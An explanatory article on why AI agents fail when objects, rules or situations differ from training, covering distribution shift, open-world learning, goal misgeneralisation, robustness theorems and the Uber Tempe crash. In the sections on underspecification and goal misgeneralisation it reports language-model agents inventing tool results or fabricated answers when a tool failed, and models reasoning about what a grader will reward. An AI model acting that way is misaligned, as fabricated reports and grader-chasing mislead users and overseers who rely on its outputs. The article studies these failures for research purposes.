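# Why AI agents fail when objects, rules or situations differ from their training

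## What counts as a novel object, a revised rule or an edge case?

An AI agent is a system that observes its surroundings, chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again, usually over many steps. Examples include warehouse robots, driverless cars, game-playing programs and language models that operate computers. Nearly all agents learn how to act from a limited set of situations, and many act badly, sometimes dangerously, when they meet something outside that set. Researchers have studied this problem under several names, including distribution shift, novelty detection, open-world learning and edge cases, whose meanings overlap but are not identical.

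Suppose a robot carries medicines and meals between hospital wards. Its developers train it on recorded and simulated runs containing corridors, lifts, beds, trolleys and nurses. The robot learns a policy, which is a mapping from what it observes (camera images, its position, the next delivery) to what it does (drive on, turn, wait, call the lift). The training distribution is the range of situations in those runs and how often each occurred. If the runs included ten thousand empty corridors and three evacuations, evacuations are in the training distribution but are very rare. Distribution shift is any difference between the situations the robot meets at work and those it met in training. Some shift is always present because no working day repeats the training runs exactly, but most of it does no harm.

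### When the inputs change and when the right response changes

Write $x$ for what the robot observes and $y$ for the right thing to do about it. The training distribution is then a joint probability with two factors:

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$$

The factor $P(x)$ describes how often each observation occurs, and $P(y \mid x)$ describes which action is right given that observation. Statisticians call a change in $P(x)$ alone covariate shift. For example, if the hospital opens a new wing with dark floors and glass doors, the camera images look different, but the robot should still stop when a person is in the way. A change in $P(y \mid x)$ is called concept shift. This happens if the hospital decides that robots must leave the main lift to patients' beds and use the service lift. The lobby looks the same, but taking the main lift is now the wrong action.

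Under covariate shift, the correct mapping from inputs to actions stays the same, so a policy that has learned it broadly enough can still work. Under concept shift, the mapping changes, and the more thoroughly the robot has learned the old one, the more reliably it will do the wrong thing. The camera image won't show the change, so the robot has to learn of it from a notice, a complaint or the consequences of its own actions.

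Textbooks also describe label shift, in which the proportions of correct responses change but each response still goes with the same kinds of scene. In a bad winter, for example, the robot has to give way to emergencies far more often, but the emergencies look the same as before. A world can therefore shift without containing anything new.

### Objects, rules and combinations

Robot researchers tend to define an unfamiliar object narrowly. In the tests of *Nexus-VLA* (2026), a system for controlling robot arms, an "unseen object" is one absent from the robot's training demonstrations, and the task stays the same. A mug can therefore count as unseen even if a vision model inside the robot's policy was trained on thousands of pictures of mugs from the web.

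Small differences from training can cause an accident. The humanoid robot in *Learning Safe Humanoid Navigation from Reduced Order Models* (2026) had trained on geometric obstacles, including railings and other thin shapes. It hit nothing in ten runs past solid, convex obstacles like those in its training. It had two collisions with ladders that had cardboard tubes sticking out, and four with cardboard tubes hanging at head height. An added safety filter, which corrects the robot's movements near obstacles, prevented all six. The experimenters chose the hanging tubes as a hard test because the robot's laser scanner barely detects thin tubes. The four collisions are therefore better evidence of how the robot handles difficult cases than of how it would perform in an average building, though some buildings do contain thin objects, such as drip stands in hospitals.

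A revised rule changes which actions the surroundings permit, what those actions lead to, or what counts as success. The new lift policy is an example. Rules here include physical regularities as well as regulations, because an agent relies on a floor to give its wheels grip in much the same way as it relies on a speed limit. *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (Langley, 2019) groups altered social norms and altered natural laws together as changes to the constraints of an environment. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) uses several chess examples to sort novelties into types. The board and pieces look the same, but a player must now capture one of each type of piece to win, or a player who captures a piece also loses one of their own.

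An edge case is a rare situation, often an unusual combination of familiar things. The robot has met parked beds, wet-floor signs and open fire doors many times. One morning it meets all three at once, and the only way past the bed crosses the wet floor and the area where the door swings. Training cannot cover such combinations one by one, because just twenty kinds of familiar thing make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, each of which can be arranged in many ways.

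*NovelCraft* (2022), a dataset of scenes from a version of the game Minecraft, distinguishes novelties from outliers by how the agent should respond. A novelty is a reason to revise the agent's model of the world, whereas an outlier is an event the model already expects, even if only rarely. By that test, an edge case such as the crowded corridor is not a novelty, because the robot has met every element of it before and needs no new knowledge. But the test assumes that the robot has a model that can combine those elements. A learned policy may not have one, in which case a situation its designers consider merely rare is new to the policy.

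### Why novelty is relative

Whether something counts as a novelty should depend on the agent's task. If builders leave a stack of plasterboard across the corridor between the pharmacy and Ward 4, it is a problem for the robot that takes medicines to Ward 4 but doesn't affect the one that takes meals from the kitchen to Ward 2. A definition that counts the stack as a novelty for both robots is of little use. The right response also depends on what the obstacle is. People tend to move out of the way by themselves, and the robot in *OSCAR* (2026), which learns whether to wait at an obstacle or go round, usually waited for them and turned back more often for chairs.

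Familiarity varies in the same way. A mass spectrometer may be a novelty to a diabetes patient and is none to the doctor who uses it, as Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds* (2024), point out. They sort novelties by their effect on a particular agent's plans:

- A prohibitive novelty defeats every plan the agent can make from what it knows, though a plan that uses new knowledge would work. (The only lift to Ward 4 now needs a badge.)
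- An obstructive novelty makes some action fail, which matters only if the agent's plan contains that action. (A side door no longer opens.)
- A beneficial novelty allows a shorter or cheaper plan. (A new passage links two wings.)
- A nuisance novelty neither blocks the task nor helps with it. (Somebody has repainted the walls.)

A repainted wall could still stop a robot that finds its way by wall colour. The categories belong to pairs of agent and change.

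A small experiment shows how far intuition can mislead here. In the CartPole problem, a standard exercise in machine learning, an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. In 2021 Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, in *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, built a near-optimal agent that simulates each push before choosing one, and then altered the physics without letting the agent update its simulation. To measure the damage they used regret, the loss from the action taken minus the loss from the best available action $a^{*}$:

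$$R(x, a) = \ell(x, a) - \ell(x, a^{*})$$

Within reasonable limits, changing gravity or the length of the pole produced no regret, because the agent's pushes were still right even though its predictions were wrong. A steady sideways force on the cart did harm performance, because it changes which push is right. For this agent and this task, altered gravity therefore hardly counts as novel, though most people would probably call it the more drastic change.

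Boult and colleagues also separate what is new in the world from what is new in the agent's observations. If the hospital closes a ward because of an infection and puts up no sign, the world has changed in a way that matters, but the camera doesn't show it. They call this imperceptible novelty, and better image analysis can't detect it.

The definition that fits agents best comes from Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, a study of language models working at a computer's command line. They start from a run in which an agent succeeded and look for the unstated assumptions behind that success, such as that it may write files to a certain folder. A novelty is a change that makes one of those assumptions false while the goal stays the same, for example if somebody makes the folder read-only. This means nobody can list the novelties in an environment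 by studying the environment alone, because the list depends on how the agent was going to do the task.

### From closed worlds to altered Monopoly

Most AI research has simplified its problems by assuming a closed world, in which the designers know in advance every concept the task will need. *Open-environment machine learning* (Zhou, 2022) describes the corresponding assumption in machine learning, that the important factors of the learning process stay constant. A driverless car in a closed world may have to cope with unusual traffic, but it will never find the bridge shut and have to work out what a car ferry is (an example from Goel and colleagues).

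In *AI in Open Worlds*, Dietterich (2024) traces doubts about the assumption through two presidential addresses to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence: Eric Horvitz's in 2008 and his own in 2016. Langley turned these doubts into a defined research task. An agent has expertise that works in a range of environments, until sudden, unannounced changes degrade its performance. From limited experience, it must find out when the changes occurred and what revised expertise would restore acceptable performance. His example is an underwater vehicle built for coastal waters that strays into a region with unfamiliar kelp, distorted sonar and, near a volcanic vent, chemical reactions that wear down its batteries. Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) usually retrains an agent over millions of trial runs, which would take too long to save a vehicle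 that is already sinking.

Langley drew on plans for SAIL-ON, a programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2019 to 2023. According to Holder and colleagues, ten teams built agents and six built tests, with a firewall between the two groups. Researchers had often tested their agents on surprises they had devised themselves and could therefore anticipate.

One of the test environments was Monopoly. In The Conversation, Mayank Kejriwal, who led the work, gave the example of a player who pays a wealth tax on passing Go instead of collecting $200. A person soon learns to keep some cash when approaching Go, but a program that prioritizes buying property may not adjust until it has run out of money. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes the test method. An agent plays a series of games, the rules change at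 a point its builders do not know, and the testers compare its win rate before and after the change.

Their Monopoly examples show again that the visible size of a change reveals little about its effect on play. Boardwalk and Park Place, the two most expensive properties on the US board, are both blue, and a player must own every property of a colour before building on any of them. If both turn lime green, the game is essentially unchanged. If only Boardwalk does, it becomes a colour group of one, so whoever buys it can start building at once, and a player who understands the game will want it badly. In another variant, every other coloured property turned green and only these two stayed blue. The demonstration's agents, none of which could adapt, often ended up with one blue property each. Neither would sell, both kept collecting $200 per lap, and the game tended to go on forever.

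Langley hoped for a theory that would generate novelties by transforming a description of the environment. Boult and colleagues object that any set of transformations one can enumerate is itself a closed world, only a bigger one. The objection seems right in principle, and it applies to Monopoly, where the testers drew on a library of 45 to 50 changes. In practice, the firewall ensures only that the changes are new to the agent and the people who built it, not to the people who wrote them.

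In a later paper, *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning* (2024), Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues set a more ambitious goal. They distinguish weak, semi-strong and strong forms of open-world learning and argue that a fully developed system should be antifragile, meaning that it should come out of a bad surprise better prepared for the next one, as an immune system does.

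### Noticing, diagnosing and revising

Adaptation means revising how one acts after a change and still achieving the original goal within its limits. Langley divides the work among a monitor that compares observations with expectations, a diagnostic part that proposes causes and chooses among them, and a repair part that corrects the faulty piece of expertise. *A Novelty-Centric Agent Architecture for Changing Worlds* (Muhammad, Sarathy and colleagues, 2021) describes detecting, characterising and accommodating a novelty, or, in plain words, noticing, diagnosing and revising.

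Suppose the hospital enforces its new policy by making the main lift ignore calls from robots. A delivery robot might not notice that the lift hasn't come, and keep calling it. It might notice but wrongly conclude that the lift is broken, and send for an engineer. Or it might read the notice on the wall, record that robots must now use the service lift, and still wait at the main one because it hasn't changed its plan. All three make the delivery late, but they need different remedies. For example, better detection of unexpected events wouldn't help in the third case, because the robot has already recorded the new rule.

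An agent can succeed without going through all three steps. Goel and colleagues note that if a road diversion leads straight onto the ferry, the car crosses the river without detecting anything new. Holder and colleagues report that some agents in SAIL-ON withstood a change because their method did not depend on the detail that had changed. They also report that the ability to characterise novelties did not significantly improve adaptation. This is some evidence against treating the steps as a procedure agents should follow. The steps are more useful for locating failures. In the command-line tasks of Singh and colleagues, for example, agents often came across evidence of the change but failed to diagnose its cause and revise their strategy.

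### Incompetence and attack

An agent that drops a tray in an ordinary corridor lacks basic skill, which is different from failing to adapt. Telling the two apart requires comparing performance with and without a change, as Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) did for simulated robot arms in *LIBERO-MAX*. They ran fourteen policies through 8,000 cases twice each. Both runs of a case have the same starting state and the same actions until one run is changed, for example by moving the target, shifting the camera or adding an obstacle. Every policy did worse after the change, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points.

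The adaptation gap, the difference between success rates before and after a change, can make a weak policy look robust, so it needs to be read alongside the starting success rate. A policy called SmolVLA had the smallest gap, but it succeeded in only 26.1% of the undisturbed runs, and the change eliminated 56.1% of those successes. MolmoAct2's success rate fell further, by 13.4 points from 80.3%, but it lost only 20.8% of the cases it could otherwise solve.

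Deliberate attack is harder to separate from novelty, because an attacker often works by creating a novel situation. Holder and colleagues count the "cyclic" attacks on Go programs as open-world novelty because opponents beat strong programs with a strategy they had rarely encountered. The mechanism inside the agent may well be the same in an attack as in an accident, but the odds of failure are different. A hospital might tolerate a weakness that chance exposes once in ten years, but an attacker who finds it can expose it every day.

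## Why does behaviour learned in training fail when conditions change?

Training adjusts a policy until it performs well on average over the training distribution. Most failures after a change in conditions arise because that average barely depends on how the policy behaves in situations that were rare or absent in training.

### What the average leaves open

Most training methods minimise an expected loss:

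$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x),\,y)\big]$$

The expected loss is the average score for how bad the policy's response $f(x)$ is, taken over many situations $x$ and their right responses $y$ drawn from the training distribution $P$. Reinforcement learning maximises expected reward instead, but it takes the same kind of average.

Each situation counts towards the average training loss in proportion to how often it occurs. The hospital robot met three evacuations and ten thousand empty corridors, so evacuations have a weight of about 0.0003. If losses run from 0 to 1, a policy that does the worst possible thing in every evacuation adds at most 0.0003 to the average, and it can offset that by driving very slightly better along empty corridors. The training runs never included a flood, so the policy's behaviour in a flood has no effect on the average loss.

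Testing doesn't usually expose the gap, because developers normally take the test set from the same data as the training set. Evacuations are therefore equally rare in both.

An agent's behaviour outside its training distribution depends on inductive bias, which is the tendency of a network and its training procedure to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. The behaviour is therefore not random. A robot that has learned to stop for nurses in blue, for example, will probably stop for a nurse in green. The average-loss argument explains how an agent with an excellent score can still fail terribly, but we can't use it to predict how often that happens.

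### Equal scores, different behaviour

A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that score about equally well on data like the training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave this problem its usual name, underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

One of their examples uses the standard model of an epidemic rather than a neural network. Early in an epidemic, the number of infected people grows at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is how fast the disease spreads and $D$ is how many days a person stays infectious. Early case counts can be used to estimate only this difference. For example, $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$ both give growth of 0.2 a day, so they fit the early data equally well. But the first pair leads to a peak with about 30% of the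 population infected at once, and the second to a peak of about 4.5%.

In their main experiments, they did something similar with image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of a standard network, ResNet-50, on the same images with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the network's starting weights. On ordinary test images, the copies had almost the same accuracy, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones.

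The spread between copies matters more here than the fall in accuracy. Some models fail because their training data is misleading. For example, one skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors draw around lesions they already suspect. But misleading data alone should make identically trained copies fail in the same way, and these copies failed differently. This suggests that the data fit both better and worse solutions, and that the random seed determined which one each copy learned.

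Those classifiers are now dated, and the evidence for language models is more mixed. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared 50 training runs of small language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes, and found that training was highly consistent apart from some outlier runs. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how far the predictions of differently seeded models diverge. Predictions converged faster and more reliably on frequent words than on rare ones, which is roughly what the average-loss argument predicts, since the data is densest for frequent words. Late in training, the predictions of larger models began to converge again, while those of smaller models did not. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) points out that two fine-tuned copies of a model can be equally accurate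 overall and still give different answers to many individual questions.

None of these models was acting as an agent. The closest evidence on agents comes from *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026), in which Lv, Wu and colleagues trained two copies of a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer map queries and do calculations by calling software tools. One copy learned by imitating correct examples and the other by reinforcement learning. Both became nearly perfect in the familiar setting. The researchers then changed the tools. When a tool returned a message saying that it was obsolete and naming a replacement, the reinforcement-trained copy switched to the new tool, but the imitation-trained copy tended to treat the message as a success, invent a result and carry on. Both copies did far worse when the order in which the tools depended on each other was reversed, even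 though the documentation stated the new order.

The two copies differed in training method as well as seed, so this is a looser test of underspecification than the image classifier test. But a developer choosing between the copies would face the same problem, because their scores in the familiar setting gave no reason to prefer either.

### The wrong goal, competently pursued

An underspecified agent may also learn a different goal from the one its designers intended. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known demonstration, using a simple platform game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. The agent trained on 100,000 varied, computer-generated levels, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The experimenters then moved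 the coin to random places that the agent could reach.

The agent still jumped over the obstacles and avoided the enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward throughout training, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

Langosco and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where an agent competently pursues the wrong goal when conditions change. "Goal" here describes behaviour, meaning that the agent acts as if it were maximising a different reward from the one used in training. They distinguish this from a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or dies, and argue that goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous because the agent can use its skills to reach very bad outcomes.

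A follow-up test showed how hard it is to guess which goal an agent has learned, because two parts of the CoinRun agent had learned different substitutes for the coin. These parts are an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic gave its highest estimates to positions next to the end wall, with or without a coin there. But when the experimenters made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, rather than stopping where the critic's estimates were highest.

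*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) connects this failure to the use of average reward in training. Suppose the right and wrong goals call for different behaviour in only a fraction $\alpha$ of training situations, and total reward in each situation runs from 0 to 1. A policy that pursues the wrong goal loses at most 1 in these situations and nothing in the others, so its average reward is at most $\alpha$ below the best possible. Real training stops short of the best possible average, say within $\varepsilon$ of it. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training can therefore end with the wrong-goal policy. This proves only that the failure is possible. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a similar, more general lemma, which states that if a training environment is ambiguous between two goals, training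 may produce an agent that optimises the wrong one in other environments.

The CoinRun experiment is now old, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses it to explain the idea. Its agent was a small network that learned one game from scratch. A language model starts with a lot of background knowledge and can be given its goal in an instruction, which might remove the ambiguity about what the goal is.

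Evidence from 2026 suggests that behaviour learned in training fails only in part when conditions change. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent moving through grid worlds always succeeded when it needed a key to open a door, but keys also influenced its behaviour when they were useless. The paper conjectures that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instruction didn't consistently override this association.

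Lv and colleagues found a failure closer to the one in CoinRun. They gave their agents tasks that were impossible because a necessary tool had failed and had no substitute. The reinforcement-trained copy often acknowledged that the tool was unavailable, then made up an answer anyway. Every task in its training had a solution, so always giving an answer had earned the same reward as answering only when it could support the answer. The researchers say only that this explanation is consistent with their results.

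A more worrying possibility is that a model learns to aim at satisfying the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. As long as the grader scores correctly, this leads to the same behaviour as aiming to do the task properly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and at OpenAI, notes that training versions of several leading models have reasoned explicitly about what the grader will reward, without special prompting. This shows that these models can represent the grader's approval as a goal, which an agent that could only run and jump had no way to do. It doesn't prove that a model would choose that approval over the user's interests when the two conflict.

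### Rare events add up

So far, rarity has been a reason why training neglects a situation. One might hope that it also makes the neglect harmless. It doesn't if there are many kinds of rare situation. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of unusual event on the road, and a car meets each kind once in 10 million miles on average. Together they occur at a rate of

$$10{,}000 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000} = \frac{1}{1{,}000}$$

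per mile. A car that drives 12,000 miles a year meets about one a month, and a fleet that drives a million miles a week meets about a thousand a week.

Now suppose a developer records 10 million miles for training. Each kind of event should turn up once on average, but if the events are independent, the chance that a given kind doesn't turn up at all is $e^{-1}$, or about 37%. So around 3,700 kinds will be missing from the data, and in use the car will meet one of them about every 2,700 miles.

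A self-driving car might meet one unusual event per 1,000 miles. If these events come from 10,000 kinds that each occur once in 10 million miles, the developer would probably record every kind in 100 million miles of driving, about ten times each. But the same overall rate could also come from a million kinds that each occur once in a billion miles, and then 100 million miles of driving would miss about 90% of them. The developer can't tell from the overall rate which case applies.

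Rarity makes it hard to prove safety as well. Suppose a developer wants to claim that an agent fails in fewer than 1 in $N$ trials. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in $N$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials would be

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^{n} \approx e^{-n/N}$$

To make the claim with 95% confidence, the developer needs the chance of such a clean record to be at most 5% for any agent whose failure rate is 1 in $N$ or worse. That requires $n \ge N \ln 20$, or about $3N$.

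To support the claim that the hospital robot has fewer than one serious failure in 10,000 deliveries, it must complete 30,000 deliveries without a serious failure, which takes 600 days at 50 deliveries a day. If one failure occurs, the number required rises to about 47,000. The calculation also assumes that the robot's software stays the same and that the trials resemble future use, so it becomes less reliable after an update to the policy or a change in the hospital.

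Testing how a car handles any particular kind of rare event takes much more driving. To show that a car mishandles one of the 10,000 kinds in fewer than 1 in 100 encounters, a developer needs 300 encounters without a mistake, or about 3 billion miles of ordinary driving. Staging the event on a test track or in a simulator is far cheaper, but the evidence applies to the staged version, and someone must think of the event first.

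### What a robust agent must have learned

A high training score doesn't guarantee robustness. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that any agent able to make good decisions under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. Such a model represents which things influence which, and how strongly.

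Correlations aren't enough, as the hospital example again shows. Suppose the corridor lights are on motion sensors and dim when nobody is there. In the robot's training data, dim lights are strongly correlated with empty corridors, so it learns to drive faster round corners in dim light. Then an electrician dims the lights at midday to repair them, and the robot speeds into a busy corridor. To get both cases right, the robot has to know that empty corridors cause dim lights and not the other way round.

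The proof recovers the causal model from the agent's choices. The method is to ask the agent what it would do if the environment changed in one way with probability $p$ and in another way with probability $1 - p$, for each value of $p$. At some value, the agent's best choice switches. That value depends on the probabilities that govern the environment, so enough questions of this kind reveal those probabilities and the causal structure. If the agent's choices are slightly worse than optimal, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the shortfall. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with a good enough causal model can make good decisions after such changes.

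This is a strong result, but its assumptions leave out much of what happens to real agents:

- The agent must cope with changes to every relevant variable in its environment. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that is robust to fewer changes to have learned part of the causal model, but they don't prove it.
- The proof considers an agent that knows what has changed. An agent that doesn't know faces a harder task, so it needs at least as much causal knowledge, but the theorem doesn't cover how it would notice the change.
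- The agent's decision doesn't affect the part of the environment that determines its success. That fits a program that labels X-rays better than a robot that can block a corridor. The authors expect the result to extend to such cases.
- The changes act on variables that already exist. A new kind of object may add a variable, and the theorem doesn't cover that.

An agent also may not be able to learn the causal model from its data. Recordings of lights and corridors may fit either direction of cause equally well. If so, the agent can't tell which is correct, however many recordings of the same kind it has, without further assumptions or data from occasions when somebody changed the lights.

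The 2025 sequel, by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, is about new goals instead of new environments. Its world model is a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. Suppose an agent can pursue any goal made up of at most $n$ sub-goals, and its chance of success is always at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. Then anyone who can question the agent about its choices can recover each transition probability $P$ with an error of at most

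$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

An agent needs a more accurate model of its environment to handle goals that take more steps. It may not need a model if it pursues only immediate outcomes.

The formula allows errors that are large relative to the probability of a rare event. With $n = 51$ and $\delta = 0.1$, if an action leads to a certain result half the time, the error is at most about 0.105, so the agent must have a fair idea of the odds. If the result follows one time in a thousand, the permitted error is about 0.007, nearly seven times the probability itself. An agent could treat that result as impossible and still meet the theorem's conditions. Richens and colleagues say that such an agent need not learn low-probability transitions, and those include many of the accidents that matter most.

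The theorem also assumes that the agent observes everything relevant, that the environment's probabilities never change and that every state is reachable from every other. Taken literally, these assumptions exclude changes to the rules and irreversible damage. The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

### Does broader training data remove the problem?

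There is good evidence that training on more varied situations reduces these failures. In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last fifth of each level, and the agent then collected coins wherever they were placed. Modest variety in the right feature of the training situations can be enough, even if it doesn't cover every case the agent will meet.

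Agents need some training levels where the right and wrong goals require different actions, but nobody has a formula for how many. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of such levels in three maze games. In one game, 1% was enough. In the other two, standard training needed about 10%. Developers also have to know what to vary. The CoinRun training levels were very diverse, but the coin was always at the end.

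Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a way to find the missing situations automatically. A second program, called the adversary, searches for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result, and training concentrates on those. In theory, this prevents goal misgeneralisation across all the levels the adversary can choose from. The method usually helped in tests, and in one game every version worked even when only 1% of levels could show whether the agent had learned the intended goal. In the most complex game, however, one version did worse than ordinary training because its estimates of the best possible result on each level were inaccurate. The method also needs a simulator that can produce situations that reveal the agent's goal, and a reward that is correct in them.

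Lv and colleagues ran the clearest test with language-model agents. They trained an agent by imitation and added three kinds of disturbed example to its training data, separately and together. In the table, the first three results are changes in accuracy from the unaltered setting, in percentage points. The last is the share of impossible tasks that the agent correctly refused.

| Added examples | Familiar tool now forbidden | Tool names a replacement | Tool order reversed | Impossible tasks refused |
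|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2% |
| Unexpected replies from tools | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7% |
| Errors with no way round them | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2% |
| Reworded tool descriptions | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1% |
| All three | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6% |

With all three kinds of example, the agent recovered most of what it had lost, even though the researchers generated the examples without reference to the specific changes in the test. This supports using broader data, but each kind mainly reduced the failures it resembled. Examples of unexpected replies almost eliminated the loss when a tool named a replacement, but barely improved refusals. The original model had refused 12.2% of the impossible tasks before any of this training, so training on successful examples alone had removed what little caution it had.

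Skill in one environment doesn't reliably carry over to others. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that most agents trained by reinforcement learning in one environment also improved in unfamiliar ones, though much less than in the one they trained on. But after training on BabyAI, a grid-world game, one model's score on the simulated online shop WebShop fell from 28.59 to 10.25, because it no longer used the shop's valid actions properly. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning in one environment often lowers success in other domains. These results show that adding a training environment can help or harm performance elsewhere, so developers have to measure its effect. Both papers tested training on one environment at a time, so they don't show that training on a broad mixture would fail.

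Broader data therefore seems to be the best general remedy for situations that developers can foresee, record or simulate. It helps less with rare events, because each tenfold increase in data may still leave most kinds unseen. It also can't teach a robot a rule that doesn't exist yet. If the hospital decides next year that robots must use the service lift, no recording made this year will include that rule. Training can at most prepare the robot to look for such changes and act on them, even when they conflict with its habits.

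## What happens when an agent meets an unfamiliar object?

To react properly to an object, the software in a robot or driverless car has to detect it, identify it, predict what it will do next and choose a movement. An unfamiliar object can cause a failure at any of these steps. Failures at different steps may lead to the same visible result, such as a collision, but the remedy depends on which step failed.

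### From sensor to movement

Suppose the hospital buys a mobile X-ray machine with a heavy arm that sticks out at chest height, and the delivery robot meets it in a corridor. The robot may not detect the arm, because its laser scanner sweeps the corridor at knee height. Similarly, the humanoid robot that walked into hanging cardboard tubes had a scanner that barely detected them.

If the robot does detect the machine, it may give it the wrong label. Many systems use a classifier with a fixed list of classes. It computes a score $z_k$ for each class and converts the scores into probabilities:

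$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

These probabilities add up to 1 over the listed classes, even if the object belongs to none of them. If the classes are trolley, bed and person, and the X-ray machine scores 2, 0 and −1, the classifier labels it "trolley" with a probability of 84%. That number means only that the machine looks more like a trolley than like a bed or a person.

The robot can identify an object correctly and still mispredict what it will do. It may recognise the X-ray machine but treat it as parked equipment when a radiographer is about to drive it across the corridor. Even if the robot predicts this correctly, it can still choose a bad movement, for example by leaving only enough room for a trolley and hitting the machine's arm.

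### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, had access to the car's recorded data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), therefore gives an unusually detailed account of how the software handled an object it could not identify.

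The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system, travelling at about 45 mph on a dry, lit street. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The woman was crossing where there was no crosswalk. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead, but the system failed at the next two steps.

Uber's system sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other". It predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class. For example, it normally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of driving along that lane. It assigned no goal to objects in the "other" class and treated them as standing still.

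When an object's classification changed, the system stopped using its tracking history. This mattered because an estimate of velocity from positions needs at least two of them:

$$v \approx \frac{x_2 - x_1}{t_2 - t_1}$$

After each change of label, the system had only the latest position to work with. The woman's label changed many times.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
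|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
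| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

Until the last two seconds, the system therefore alternated between two wrong predictions. Just after it changed her label, it predicted that she would stay where she was. If the label lasted a little longer, it predicted that she would travel along the road, as a car or a cyclist would. Neither prediction put her in the car's path, so the car did not brake for her. It slowed slightly, but only because its route included a right turn ahead.

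A stable and correct label might not have been enough either. Uber's designers gave pedestrians an explicit goal only near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, the system could use only a person's observed movement to predict that they would cross, and only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. It never classified this woman as one, which the NTSB attributes to a design that did not account for people crossing away from crosswalks.

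Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met such people, and the company's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. More driving alone would probably not have fixed the problem, because the faulty assumption was part of the system's design.

The car had enough room to stop. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. Within those limits, a car travelling at 44.8 mph needs about 42 metres to stop. The car was about 74 metres from the point of impact when the system first predicted that the woman would move along the next lane.

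The system predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late for the car to avoid her within its braking limits. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard. After the delay, the system sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown, since its designers had not allowed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The car hit her at 39 mph.

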